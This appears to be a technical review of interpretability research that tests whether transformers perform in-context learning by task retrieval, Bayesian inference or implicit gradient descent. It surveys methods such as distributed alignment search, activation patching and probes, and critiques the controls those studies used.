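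Sutter and colleagues tested whether gradient descent can find such maps in practice. On indirect object identification, nonlinear maps reached 100% IIA even in randomly initialised Pythia models, so a high IIA does not require a learned mechanism. With linear maps, IIA followed the model's own performance more closely as training progressed.

One reply is that a genuine match should generalise. The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but not that a map fitted to some prompts will work on others. In a further experiment, Sutter and colleagues used different names in the training and test prompts, and the fitted map had low interchange intervention accuracy on the new names. However, the maps in their main experiments did generalise to unseen prompts. So a useful test must change something substantial between the training and test prompts, such as the vocabulary or the task.

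Geiger, Harding and Icard connect the problem to older "triviality arguments" in philosophy in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025). These arguments suggest that a system implements far too many computations if any mapping from physical states to computational states is allowed. Geiger and colleagues argue that the question of which mappings to allow is best explored in connection with generalisation and prediction.

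Another response is to allow only linear maps, as Muratore and Mathis do for this reason. This restriction makes a positive result more informative, but a negative one less so, because a network may store a variable nonlinearly. However, Sutter and colleagues found that even linear maps sometimes had an IIA higher than the network's own accuracy on the task, which suggests that the map had learned part of the task itself.

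### Several explanations of one network

Several explanations can pass the same tests even without elaborate maps. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once: Is Mechanistic Interpretability Identifiable?* (unrelated to the similarly titled study of task mixtures), Méloux and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network was small enough for them to list every circuit, meaning every subset of neurons and connections that leads from input to output. More than one circuit passed the usual criteria, so those criteria did not identify a unique explanation.

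One study found 85 circuits that reproduced a network's behaviour perfectly, with an average of 536 consistent interpretations each. It also tested two algorithms for XOR and found 159 ways of matching them to the network with perfect interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), including at least one for each algorithm.

The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the networks' hidden layers grew from two to five neurons. Training one network on several logic gates reduced this number, but only up to about four gates. This suggests that testing a network on more varied behaviour may rule out some explanations, although more than one remained.

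These tiny networks differ greatly from language models, and a task with two binary inputs offers few ways to tell explanations apart. Many of the matches also map the same algorithm to different neurons. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes the general point that agreement under interventions does not alone show where a network represents each variable. For the three accounts, uncertainty about where the variables are represented matters less than uncertainty about which algorithm the network uses.

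Méloux and colleagues consider whether an explanation needs to be unique, since several may be equally useful for prediction or control. But a study that aims to choose between accounts has to exclude some of them, so showing that one fits isn't enough. The study should compare the result of the same intervention with each rival's prediction, as in the five tests above, and report which rivals fail.

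### Controls for a discriminating study

Adding any large vector can disrupt a network, so a study should compare its task vector with random vectors of the same length. This control is easy to beat because a random vector barely affects any particular direction that the network uses. In GPT-2 small's 768-dimensional residual stream, the cosine similarity between two random directions typically has a magnitude of only about 0.04. A harder control is the difference between two states from the same task, scaled to the same length. This vector lies in directions along which the network's states naturally vary, but adding it shouldn't change the task. When the experiment swaps a subspace, the control subspaces should have the same number of dimensions and go through the same search.

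Patching in donor states from different tasks tests whether the output follows the content of the transplanted state. Suppose the base prompt demonstrates copying and ends with "child". A donor state from a prompt that demonstrates opposites should change the output to "adult", and one from a prompt that demonstrates plurals should change it to "children". A donor state from another copying prompt should leave the output as "child". If all three only stop the model from copying, the patch has damaged the base task without transferring a new one.

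A fitted direction or map may succeed only because it has learned the expected answers, so experimenters need to test it on held-out tasks, not just on new prompts from the same tasks. For example, they could fit a map on opposites, plurals and translation into French, then freeze it and test it on past tenses. Mueller and colleagues apply a similar principle in their benchmark, whose private test set for indirect object identification contains names and objects that are missing from the public data. If the map fails on held-out tasks, it has not revealed a general task variable, but the retrieval account could still be correct because a network may store each task in a different direction.

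The experimenter should also run the same test on networks that contain a known mechanism. Mueller and colleagues trained a model to implement a known circuit to check whether methods find the right connections. For in-context learning, the experimenter could build one transformer that takes gradient steps on the demonstrations and another that selects from stored tasks, then choose prompts on which their outputs agree. The effect of editing the estimate should shrink in the first network, while the effect of editing the task index should persist in the second. If the procedure gives the same result for both, or finds either mechanism in a network with random weights, it can't distinguish the accounts in a trained model.

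## Do small transformers form an estimate of the task that can be edited?

The tests above assume that a network holds its estimate of the task in some activation that an experimenter can edit. A transformer could also do without one. Given the demonstrations 1 → 2 and 2 → 4 and the query 3, it might work out that the rule is to double the input, store that rule and apply it. Or it might compare the query with each demonstration and average their answers, giving more weight to similar inputs:

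$$\hat{y}_\star = \frac{\sum_i K(x_i, x_\star)\, y_i}{\sum_i K(x_i, x_\star)}$$

Here *K* scores how similar two inputs are. Statisticians call this kernel regression, and an attention head at the query position computes almost the same formula. Nothing in the calculation represents the task. The method works well between known inputs but poorly beyond them, because an average of 2 and 4 can never reach 6, the right answer in this case.

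Both the retrieval account and the stronger Bayesian claim, that some state holds the posterior, require a state that identifies the task. Learned optimisation may not require one, because the attention head described earlier makes the same prediction at the query as one gradient step would, without forming *w* anywhere. Failing to find an estimate of the task is therefore weaker evidence against learned optimisation than against the other two accounts.

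### Searching for a task variable

*Does learning the right latent variables necessarily improve in-context learning?* (Mittal, Elmoznino et al., 2024) compared standard transformers with transformers that had to summarise the task. The standard model had eight layers, and the query could attend to every demonstration. In the other design, a four-layer transformer compressed the demonstrations into one short vector, the bottleneck, and a separate network received only that vector and the query. The two designs had similar numbers of weights, and each prompt had 16 to 128 demonstrations.

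To look for an editable task variable, they used a version of distributed alignment search (DAS), the method behind the disputed GPT-2 results described above. DAS swaps values along directions rather than swapping individual neurons, because a variable can be spread across several neurons. Suppose a network with two neurons stores a variable along the direction (0.6, 0.8). A base state of (2, 1) then holds the value 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2, and a source state of (1, 8) holds 7. Copying only the first neuron from the source gives 1.4, and copying only the second gives 7.6. To transfer exactly 7, the base state has to move by 5 along the direction, which gives (5, 5) and leaves everything at right angles to the direction unchanged.

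With several directions, the patched state is

$$\tilde{h} = h_{\text{base}} + \Pi\,\Pi^\top (h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{base}})$$

where the columns of Π are the directions to swap, each of length one and at right angles to the others. DAS fits Π by gradient descent while the network's weights stay fixed, and the experimenter then scores it on pairs of prompts that played no part in the fitting.

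Mittal and colleagues ran this search on Alchemy, a puzzle in which potions transform stones. Three hidden components define each task: a graph of possible transformations, a map from visible to underlying potions, and a similar map for stones. This gives 109 × 48 × 32 = 167,424 possible tasks. The source and base tasks differed in one component, and the researchers looked for ten directions that encoded that component. Swapping these directions should produce the new task's answer if the network stores the task and then applies it, but no such swap should work if the network compares the query with the demonstrations.

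Changing one component often leaves the answer to a particular query unchanged, so they scored the swaps relative to doing nothing:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{IIA} - \text{baseline}}{1 - \text{baseline}}$$

If the unedited network already gives the required answer 40% of the time, a patch that is right 70% of the time scores 0.3/0.6 = 0.5. Mittal and colleagues show their scores only in a bar chart, without printed values. They report that they could produce the correct new answers by editing the bottleneck, but could not do so in the standard model.

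All information about the demonstrations passes through the bottleneck, so replacing the whole vector would have given the source task's answer however the network had organised that information. The success is informative because ten fixed directions were enough for many pairs of tasks. Those directions may still not isolate the graph, for example, from the two maps. The source and base shared the other components, so a subspace that mixed all three would also have passed. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, the original work on DAS, reports a similar case, in which a representation that perfectly matched one variable, whether one word entails another, was made up of representations of the words themselves.

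### What a failed search can show

The failure in the standard model is evidence against a task variable that lies in ten directions at the site searched, but the model might still have one. *Interpretability at Scale* points out that plain DAS requires the experimenter to choose the number of directions, and the variable might need more than ten. It might be stored nonlinearly, or gradient descent might have missed it. The query could also have attended to the original demonstrations again after the edit, which is impossible in the model with the bottleneck.

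Or the network might spread the task over many positions, so that editing one has little effect. *Single-Position Intervention Fails* reports an extreme case in Llama-3.2-3B, a 28-layer language model. Probes identified the task with 100% accuracy, but replacing the activation at a single position never transferred the task at any layer tested.

Mittal and colleagues don't say which layers and positions of the standard model they searched. Because their source and base runs used the same query, a subspace that held only the finished answer could have passed the test late in the network, at the query's position. The failure therefore suggests that they searched somewhere else or that the fitting went badly.

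Other standard transformers do contain an editable estimate. *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) trained two-layer transformers from scratch to add an unknown number *k*, as in 5 → 9, 3 → 7, 1 → 5. As in the blending test above, hard retrieval predicts that the output will jump between two values of *k*, while a continuous estimate predicts intermediate values. The task vectors lay almost entirely on a line, and moving along it approximately interpolated *k*. This counts against hard retrieval, but because the task is linear, averaging over several values of *k* would give the same mean prediction as a single estimate.

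Whether a small transformer forms an editable estimate of the task may depend on the task and the training. According to *Next-Token Prediction Should be Ambiguity-Sensitive* (2025), Yang and colleagues (2025) found that task vectors often fail to form, and proposed an extra training loss that forces them to appear.

### A correct estimate, badly used

The bottleneck gave no significant advantage on unfamiliar inputs. Mittal and colleagues had expected it to help, because a network that has inferred the rule should be able to apply it anywhere, whereas one that averages nearby answers should fail far from the demonstrations. They tested regression and classification on queries with three times the usual spread, and the puzzles on new combinations of familiar components. In regression, every model did much worse on the distant queries, though the standard transformer's performance dropped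 slightly less than the others'.

The estimate itself was usually good. In most of the tasks, a linear probe could read the true task from the bottleneck, far more accurately than from the raw demonstrations. Training the network explicitly to put the task there barely changed its performance. But when Mittal and colleagues replaced the second network with the correct formula, such as the inner product of *w* and the query, most of the problem disappeared. (Nonlinear regression was an exception, probably because its task, the weights of another neural network, is too hard to infer.)

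The later layers had therefore learned to use the estimate only for typical queries. Even if an edit changed the estimated task correctly, the network might still answer an unusual query wrongly. Experimenters therefore need to test edits on queries that the unedited network handles well.

### A task subspace in a language model

The closest result to a positive one for standard models comes from a much larger network. Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning*, start from linear regression in which *w* varies along only *r* of the *d* possible directions. They prove that ridge regression then splits into an *r*-dimensional regression and a leakage term from the irrelevant directions. The *r*-dimensional estimate is also a Bayesian posterior mean, so the theory favours neither Bayesian inference nor optimisation, but it suggests that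 a network should hold the task in a small part of its residual stream.

They tested this in Llama-3-8B, with 12 demonstrations per prompt of relations such as country → capital. If a small subspace carries the task, patching it from a clean run should restore accuracy, and patching everything else should not. If the information is spread evenly, the effect should grow with the number of dimensions patched. The results at layer 30 were:

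| Patched from the clean run | Dimensions | Accuracy | Share of gap restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 40.0% | 0% |
| Task subspace | 73 | 60.5% | 78.8% |
| Everything except the task subspace | 4,023 | 40.0% | 0% |
| Whole state | 4,096 | 65.5% | 98.1% |

The clean prompts gave 66.0%. Tang and colleagues also swapped the subspace between two relations. The model's answer switched to the injected relation in 58.8% of cases, compared with 2.3% for a random subspace of the same size, 3.3% for one fitted to unrelated relations, and 2.5% with no patch.

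These controls show that the subspace is special, but it may carry the answer rather than the task. Layer 30 is near the end of a 32-layer model. The clean and corrupted runs shared a query, and the swaps used entities that take part in both relations, so transferring the task would have the same effect as transferring the finished answer. Restoration was near zero up to layer 14 and rose steeply only after layer 21. We would also expect this if the patch worked only once the answer was nearly complete.

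The size of the subspace is further evidence for this. Tang and colleagues chose the directions that varied most closely with a matrix of targets. Labels for their 34 relations could define at most 34 directions, so a subspace of 68 to 73 dimensions must reflect more than which relation applies. Repeating the swap with different queries in the two prompts would help settle the question.

### Matching the posterior and removing a head

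Researchers who study Bayesian inference in small transformers can calculate the correct posterior and compare it with the network's predictions. Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, did so with one-to-one mappings between 20 inputs and 20 outputs. Each sequence used a new mapping and revealed it one pair at a time. There are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ such mappings, so a network cannot succeed by retrieving one from its training data. Under Bayes' rule, every output not yet used is equally likely for the next input. After *k* pairs, the uncertainty, measured as entropy, should be

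$$H = \log_2(20 - k)$$

With 12 pairs revealed, eight outputs remain and the entropy is 3 bits.

A six-layer transformer with 2.67 million weights matched this entropy with an average error of 0.003 bits. This accuracy rules out retrieval of whole mappings, but a network could achieve it without computing a posterior over them. It could eliminate the outputs it has seen and spread the probability evenly over the rest, which gives exactly the same predictions.

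Agarwal and colleagues also tested a transformer on sequences from hidden Markov models, with a description of the hidden Markov model at the start of each prompt. The transformer's error was 0.000075 bits at the training length of 20 steps and 0.029 bits at 50. Another transformer of about the same size, from their comparison of architectures, had an error of 0.049 bits on this task, so this precision depends heavily on the training set-up.

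To find out how the network handles the mappings, they ablated its attention heads one at a time. One head in the first layer mattered far more than any other. They call it the "hypothesis-frame head" and propose that it sets up a slot for each possible answer, which later layers then eliminate. As further evidence, they report that the first layer's keys for different symbols are closer to perpendicular than random vectors are, with an average overlap of 0.052 instead of 0.082.

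The ablation shows that the network needs the head, but nearly every account predicts that. A head that only recorded which symbols were inputs and which were outputs would be just as necessary, whether later layers eliminated hypotheses, compared the query with earlier pairs or did something else. Distinct keys are useful for any kind of lookup. Large relative effects can also mislead when the original error is tiny. Removing any whole layer raised the error more than tenfold, but the original error was 0.003 bits, so a tenfold increase brings it to only 0.03 bits. A network without attention, which failed the task, had an error of 1.85 bits.

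A test would be harder to pass by accident if the edit had to produce a predicted result. Suppose 12 pairs have used up 12 of 20 outputs, including "7", and the remaining eight each have a probability of 1/8. If the network keeps a record of eliminated outputs, erasing the entry for "7" should make "7" available again. Each of the nine candidates should then have a probability of 1/9, and the entropy should rise from 3 to 3.17 bits. Damage to the network could easily raise the entropy, but it would be unlikely to produce that distribution.

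### Beliefs in the residual stream

In a hidden Markov model with four states, the posterior over states is four probabilities that sum to one, so it can be drawn as a point in a tetrahedron, with certainty about one state at each corner. Shai and colleagues (2024) found that transformers trained on sequences from hidden Markov models can represent this geometry in their residual streams, so that a linear map recovers each posterior's position.

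*Markovian Circuit Tracing* (Abdullah X, 2026) tested how much such a finding reveals about learning. It trained 15 two-layer transformers on four-state processes in which the visible symbols gave strong, moderate or weak evidence of the state. If training creates the representation of beliefs, a probe should do better on trained networks than on untrained ones. On the trained networks, probes explained 93%, 85% and 78% of the variance in the exact beliefs, but they did about equally well on networks with random weights. A probe given only the last four symbols did as well or better. The recent input already contained the information, and random attention weights preserved enough of it for the probe.

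X then replaced the activation at one position with the average activation for a chosen hidden state. If the network uses that state as the Bayesian account predicts, its output should move towards that state's symbol probabilities. With strong evidence, the distance from this target (the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for a perfect match) fell from 0.785 to 0.323, while inserting the wrong state raised it to 0.938. With moderate evidence, it fell from 0.385 to 0.188, compared with 0.394 for the wrong state. With weak evidence, the right and wrong states worked equally well.

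The remaining distance doesn't count against Bayesian inference, because the target assumes certainty about the next state, which even an ideal observer of these processes never has. For example, the fourth state never has a probability above 0.25 before its symbol appears. The site of the patch is a more serious problem. By the usual numbering of layers, it comes after the second and last layer. The network computes its output directly from that activation, so the edit shows how the output varies with the activation but tells us little about how earlier layers use a belief.

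### Editing a belief about a hidden cause

Mohammadpour and Franke edited a belief and checked two linked predictions, using the joint dependency intervention introduced above. They trained 45 transformers, each with two layers, one attention head per layer and 4,051 weights. The training sequences were shuffled triplets of a cause and its two effects. Each of the three contexts had its own symbols and its own probability that an effect matched its cause (0.7, 0.8 or 0.9). In one context per network, they did not train the network to predict the cause after both effects.

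As with the coin flips above, each observed effect should change the log-odds of a positive cause by a fixed amount:

$$\lambda = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Two effects that agree should therefore count double, and two that disagree should cancel.

The networks divide this calculation into two parts. Attention roughly averages the symbols seen so far in the triplet, which gives one direction in the residual stream, the belief coordinate, a value of +1 for positive evidence, −1 for negative evidence and 0 for a conflict. Two positive effects give +1, the same as one, so this coordinate represents the direction of the evidence but not its amount. The final layer normalisation accounts for the amount. Averaging the vectors for two different variables partly cancels them, which shortens the residual stream, and rescaling the shorter stream magnifies the belief coordinate. In the withheld case the stream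 shrank only 67% as much as in the other contexts, so the networks underestimated the combined evidence from two effects.

Mohammadpour and Franke then added multiples of one unit to the belief coordinate, just after the attention layer that does the averaging. If *q* is the network's probability that the cause is positive, and *s* its probability that the unseen effect is positive, Bayes' rule requires

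$$2s - 1 = (2p - 1)(2q - 1)$$

In a triplet with *p* = 0.8 and one positive effect so far, the cause should be positive with probability 0.80 and the other effect with probability 0.68. An edit that adds one unit of evidence should raise these probabilities to 0.94 and 0.765. If the edit only affected the output for the cause, the probability for the other effect would stay at 0.68. A network that committed to the more likely value of the cause, as in hard retrieval, would give the other effect a probability of 0.80 both before and after the edit.

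Adding one unit to the coordinate changed the log-odds of the cause by slightly less than λ. After two effects, the same edit had an impact larger by almost exactly the factor the normalisation step implied. The prediction for the unseen effect followed Bayes' rule across the range of edits, most closely in contexts where causes and effects were strongly linked. This is good evidence that later parts of the network use the coordinate as a belief about the cause. The required relation between *q* and *s* has no free parameters.

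The result provides less evidence about gradient descent. Only one of the two attention layers in these networks does useful work, and the edit comes after it. No later component could use the symbols again to correct the edited estimate, so the edit's persistence doesn't test whether the networks implement an optimiser.

### How far is this in-context learning?

The hidden cause is like the choice between coins A and B. The observations have two possible sources, and the network weighs them by the evidence in its context. In that limited sense, the experiment is a small example of the Bayesian account, and also of soft retrieval, because the network learned both sources in training.

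But the networks never learn a new task from the prompt. Each triplet is independent of the others, so earlier triplets are useless as demonstrations, and all the evidence comes from one or two symbols. The weights already contain the meaning of each symbol and the strength of each link. Even the withheld context was mostly familiar, because the networks had trained on its symbols and on predicting its cause from a single effect. They generalised from training by applying a way of combining evidence, learned in two contexts, to a third.

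A closer test would give the symbols new roles in every sequence, so that the network had to learn them from earlier triplets, and would then edit what the network had learned. Yan and colleagues come closer to this by editing mixtures of task vectors in networks that infer a die or a Markov chain from a long run of its outputs.

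## Is there causal evidence that transformers run gradient descent on the prompt?

There is causal evidence that the simplest transformers run gradient descent on the prompt. Researchers took one-layer networks without softmax (the step that makes attention weights sum to one) and blended their trained weights with hand-built weights that implement a gradient step. The blended networks worked as well as the originals. For deeper networks, the evidence is mostly probes and outputs that match those of gradient descent, and for language models it is weaker still.

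### A gradient step in one attention layer

Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, designed a single attention layer that takes one gradient step on a regression problem. Each demonstration is one token that holds an input $x_i$ and its answer $y_i$, and the query token holds its input and a zero. For a starting estimate $W_0$, the key, query, value and output matrices are

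$$W_K = W_Q = \begin{pmatrix} I & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \quad W_V = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ W_0 & -I \end{pmatrix}, \quad P = \frac{\eta}{N} I$$

Only the demonstrations supply keys and values. The keys and queries contain only the inputs, and each value is the current error $W_0 x_i - y_i$. The matrix *P* multiplies the result by the step size η divided by the number of demonstrations *N*.

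Suppose the demonstrations are 1 → 2 and 2 → 4, the query is 3, $W_0$ is zero and η/*N* is 0.1. The query's match scores with the two keys are 3 × 1 = 3 and 3 × 2 = 6, and the values are −2 and −4. The layer adds 0.1 × (3 × −2 + 6 × −4) = −3 to the query token's zero, and the readout flips the sign to give a prediction of 3. The earlier calculation gives the same prediction, because one gradient step from zero gave *w* = 1, and 1 × 3 = 3.

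In the same pass, the layer lowers the demonstrations' stored answers from 2 and 4 to 1 and 2, which are the errors that *w* = 1 leaves. A further layer with the same weights fits those errors and so takes the next step:

| | Stored for 1 → 2 | Stored for 2 → 4 | Stored for the query | Implied *w* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| After layer 1 | 1 | 2 | −3 | 1 |
| After layer 2 | 0.5 | 1 | −4.5 | 1.5 |
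| After layer 3 | 0.25 | 0.5 | −5.25 | 1.75 |

The prediction approaches 6, the right answer, although no token ever holds *w*. By contrast, *What Learning Algorithm Is In-Context Learning?* (Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) describes a network that writes *w* into the residual stream. The paper proves that a transformer layer can copy entries between positions, multiply them, divide them or take weighted sums. A chain of such layers computes $w \cdot x$, subtracts *y*, multiplies the error by *x* and uses the result to correct *w*. A variant updates the exact ridge-regression solution instead, but needs a residual stream whose length grows with the square of the number of dimensions.

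Neither construction shows whether training produces such weights, or whether a trained network would store the estimate in one place or spread it across all tokens.

### Matching outputs and intermediate quantities

If each layer takes one gradient step, only a deep network should come close to the least-squares answer. Akyürek and colleagues trained transformers of different depths on eight-dimensional linear rules without noise. Single-layer networks matched one step of gradient descent most closely, though not well. Networks with two to four layers were closest to ridge regression, and those with eight or more matched ordinary least squares. Ridge regression is also a Bayesian posterior mean, so these outputs don't show which algorithm the networks use.

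Akyürek and colleagues then trained probes to read the moment vector $X^\top y$ (the sum of each input times its answer) and the least-squares estimate of *w* from networks that had learned four-dimensional rules. The probes recovered the moment vector from about layer 7 and *w* from about layer 12. Gradient descent from zero would produce this order, because it computes the moment vector in its first step and approaches *w* later. Solving the equations directly would produce the same order, because it also requires the moment vector before *w* can be obtained.

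A probe with a hidden layer outperformed a linear one, which suggests that the networks store these quantities nonlinearly, unlike either construction. As a control, Akyürek and colleagues trained transformers on a single fixed rule, which requires no in-context learning. Probes recovered the moment vector much less well from those networks. Learning from the prompt therefore makes this information available, but soft retrieval could use it too, because a stored task's squared error on the demonstrations depends only on the moment vector, the matrix $X^\top X$ and the sum of the squared answers.

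Von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, looked for an optimiser in networks that had trained only to predict the next item in a sequence. A hidden matrix turned each state $s_t$ into the next, so every pair of neighbouring states served as a demonstration. An optimiser spread over several layers predicts that probes for the next state should improve with depth, and they did. But any network that refines its answer gradually would show this. A more specific probe looked for

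$$\left(S_{t-1}S_{t-1}^\top + \tfrac{1}{\lambda} I\right)^{-1} s_t$$

This quantity is the current state multiplied by the inverse matrix from ridge regression, where the columns of $S_{t-1}$ are the earlier states. It also became easier to read out in deeper layers and with longer contexts. Computing the Bayesian posterior mean requires this quantity, whereas only averaging the outcomes of similar past states does not.

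On regression prompts, where inputs and answers alternate, the same networks' error rose briefly before it fell. Von Oswald and colleagues trace this to the first layer, which pairs every token with its neighbour and so treats each answer as if it were the input for the next example. Least squares applied to the same wrong pairs gave a similar rise. This supports the claim that the network fits a linear model to neighbouring tokens, whether by gradient descent or some other procedure.

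### Replacing weights and layers

The first von Oswald study intervened on weights as well as comparing outputs. The researchers trained one linear attention layer on ten-dimensional rules, with ten demonstrations per prompt. If the layer had learned to take a gradient step, its weights should match the hand-built ones, apart from a rescaling that leaves the output unchanged. A network that averages the two sets of weights should then do as well as either. If the layer had reached similar predictions another way, the averaged network would probably do worse. After the rescaling, the trained, hand-built and averaged networks all had the same loss.

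The trained layer also failed in the same way as gradient descent. A step size that suits inputs between −1 and 1 is too large for a wider range, so gradient descent soon becomes inaccurate there, whereas least squares would remain exact. On wider inputs, the layer's loss rose just as gradient descent's did. Von Oswald and colleagues also applied the layer repeatedly, although it was trained for a single pass. Both the layer and gradient descent diverged with full-sized updates, but steadily lowered the loss for 50 steps when each update was scaled to 75% of its size.

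This is convincing evidence about what the layer computes. Calling the layer an optimiser is partly a choice of words because, as von Oswald and colleagues point out, a single gradient step from zero is also a form of kernel smoothing, which is closely related to the kernel regression described earlier. The two descriptions differ only with more layers, when an optimiser fits the remaining errors.

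With more layers, the networks outperformed plain gradient descent. Von Oswald and colleagues matched them with a variant called GD++, which also transforms the inputs at each step:

$$x_j \leftarrow (I - \gamma X X^\top)\, x_j$$

Here the columns of *X* are the inputs. The transformation shrinks inputs most in the directions where they are large. For example, if the curvature is 10 in one direction and 1 in another, a γ of 0.05 changes these to 2.5 and 0.9. The ratio falls from 10 to about 2.8, so gradient descent converges faster.

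When the network applied the same layer two or ten times, blending its weights with a hand-built version of GD++ again did not raise the loss. In a five-layer network with different weights in each layer, the blend raised the loss for most training runs. This could mean that the network used another algorithm, but von Oswald and colleagues suspect that their rescaling caused the increase, because the scales of different layers affect one another.

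In their later study, von Oswald and colleagues solved the blending problem for deep linear networks. They compressed the description of each attention head from 3,200 numbers to 16, and could blend it with the trained weights with almost no loss. But they found this description hard to interpret as an optimiser, so they turned to probes. The substitution shows that a simple algorithm can replace the trained one, but not that this algorithm is gradient descent.

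They intervened on standard transformers by replacing one softmax attention layer at a time with a linear layer trained to reproduce its outputs. The gradient constructions use linear attention after an initial copying step, so if a transformer implements them, replacing any layer after the first should do little harm. A network that retrieves the best-matching past state, as an induction head does, relies on softmax to focus sharply on that state, so the replacement should raise its loss. With enough input dimensions, replacing the second or any later layer barely changed the loss, while replacing the first did more harm. This is evidence against best-match copying in the later layers, but it doesn't identify the linear computation they perform.

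An optimiser also needs a starting estimate, which can depend on training. In the one-layer regression networks, this estimate was close to zero when the attention weights started training at small values. The one-layer network for sequences matched gradient descent perfectly only when von Oswald and colleagues fitted a starting estimate as well as a step size. In directions the demonstrations don't cover, gradient descent keeps its starting value and a Bayesian learner keeps the mean of its prior, so finding that a network keeps a default value in those directions doesn't help to choose between the two accounts.

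### Gradient descent or Newton's method?

Gradient descent multiplies the error in each direction by a constant factor at every step, while Iterative Newton squares it. If the relative error starts at 50% and gradient descent halves it each time, getting below one in a million takes 19 steps with gradient descent and five with Iterative Newton. In *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, Fu and colleagues used this difference to ask which method a trained transformer resembles.

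They trained a 12-layer transformer on 20-dimensional rules with up to 40 demonstrations. They then froze it, trained a new readout for each layer, and found how many steps of gradient descent, and how many of Newton's method, best matched each readout's errors. If each layer takes a fixed number of gradient steps, the matching number for gradient descent should rise linearly with depth. It rose exponentially, and some single layers made as much progress as hundreds of gradient steps. The matching number for Newton's method rose linearly between layers 3 and 9, by about three iterations per layer.

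Inputs that vary much more in some directions than in others widen the gap between gradient descent and Newton's method. Fu and colleagues gave half the directions 100 times the variance of the rest, and chose new directions for every prompt so that the network could not learn a fixed correction. Gradient descent then needed about 2,000 steps to converge. The transformer still matched about 21 iterations of Newton's method, as it had on evenly spread inputs.

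These results make plain gradient descent very unlikely in this network, but they don't establish Newton's method. Fu and colleagues claim only that the network approximates some second-order method, meaning one that uses curvature as well as slope. Another such method, BFGS, fitted similarly well. Their construction performs one Newton iteration per layer and needs eight extra layers, so 12 layers would allow four iterations rather than 21. They also cite Vladymyrov and colleagues (2024), who found that a variant of gradient descent can imitate Newton's method. The readouts also come from probes rather than interventions, so they aren't causal evidence.

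### Where least squares extrapolates and transformers don't

Gradient descent from zero, Newton's method and least squares all predict a weighted sum of the answers in the prompt, with weights that depend only on the inputs. This makes them easier to test as a group, because multiplying every answer by ten should also multiply the prediction by ten.

Naim, Bolte and Asher (2025), in *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning*, trained 12-layer transformers on polynomials with coefficients between −1 and 1, then tested them on larger coefficients without changing the range of inputs. Least squares should remain exact. A Bayesian predictor whose prior covers only the training range should settle on the nearest coefficients it allows. For straight lines and a long context, one can calculate roughly how large that predictor's mean squared error would be:

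| Range of test coefficients | Least squares | Transformer | Prior limited to training range (calculated) | Always answering 0 (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | 0 | 0.000009 | 0 | 0.44 |
| −2 to 2 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.22 | 1.8 |
| −5 to 5 | 0 | 4.3 | 5.7 | 11 |
| −10 to 10 | 0 | 27 | 32 | 44 |

The transformer extrapolated a little, but with large coefficients its predictions were much closer to those of the limited prior than to those of least squares. Naim and colleagues suspected that the network had learned the right rule but the final normalisation step was capping its output, in which case removing the step should restore the right answers. When they removed it from the trained network, the error rose sharply even on familiar coefficients, perhaps because the readout had not been trained on unnormalised states. They then trained a network without the step, which did very well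 within the training range, but its error still grew steeply outside it.

So these networks do not run a regression algorithm that works at any scale, but they could still approximate one within the range they trained on. For instance, their MLPs may have learned to multiply only numbers of the sizes seen in training. The one-layer networks that closely matched gradient descent had no softmax, MLP or normalisation. Such a layer can do little other than multiply and add, so its architecture provides much of what a standard transformer would have to learn.

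### Has anyone edited the estimate?

The most direct test would be to change an intermediate estimate and measure how much of the change later layers remove. A search of papers from 2025 and 2026 found no experiment that does this in a network performing in-context regression.

In the worked example above, the edit must change the demonstrations' stored errors as well as the query's stored value. To raise the implied *w* from 1 to 1.8 after the first layer, the experimenter must change the query's value from −3 to −5.4 and the demonstrations' errors from 1 and 2 to 0.2 and 0.4. The next layer then brings *w* to 1.9, compared with 1.5 without the edit, so the gap between the two runs halves from 0.8 to 0.4, as gradient descent predicts. If the experimenter changes only the query's value, the next layer adds the same amount as without the edit, and *w* becomes 2.3. The gap stays at 0.8 even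 though the network is running gradient descent. If an edit made only at the final position persists, that is therefore not evidence against an optimiser of this design.

The nearest published work concerns ordinary language models. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* adds a disturbance Δ to the input of a layer and records how that layer's contribution changes:

$$b'(\Delta) = \mathrm{Layer}_{i+1}(x_i + \Delta)$$

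The study also examines whether the correction is confined to particular directions. The same measurement in a regression network could test whether the correction changes with the inputs in the prompt, as it must under gradient descent.

### Is prompting a language model like fine-tuning it?

Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, proposed that demonstrations act on a language model as fine-tuning does. Fine-tuning means training the model further, which changes its weights. Their argument starts from an attention head without softmax, whose output splits into a part from the query text and a part from the demonstrations:

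$$W_{\text{ZSL}}\,q + \sum_i (W_V x'_i)(W_K x'_i)^\top q = (W_{\text{ZSL}} + \Delta W)\,q$$

Here *q* is the query vector, the $x'_i$ are the demonstration tokens, and $W_{\text{ZSL}}$ represents what the head does without demonstrations. The sum over demonstrations has the form of a change in weights, and Dai and colleagues interpret it as the result of gradient descent.

One test of whether prompting is implicit fine-tuning compared the two methods, using the same examples, in GPT models with 1.3 and 2.7 billion weights on six classification datasets. If prompting is implicit fine-tuning, both methods should correct the same errors and move the attention outputs in the same direction. Of the answers that fine-tuning corrected, prompting also corrected 86% in the smaller model and 89% in the larger one. The two methods' changes to the attention outputs had average cosine similarities of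 0.19 and 0.23, respectively, compared with about zero for random changes.

Two methods that both help with a task will correct many of the same errors, however they work. Fine-tuning and demonstrations also improved accuracy by different amounts. On one set of film reviews, the smaller model was right 70.5% of the time without examples, 73.9% after fine-tuning and 92.7% with demonstrations in the prompt.

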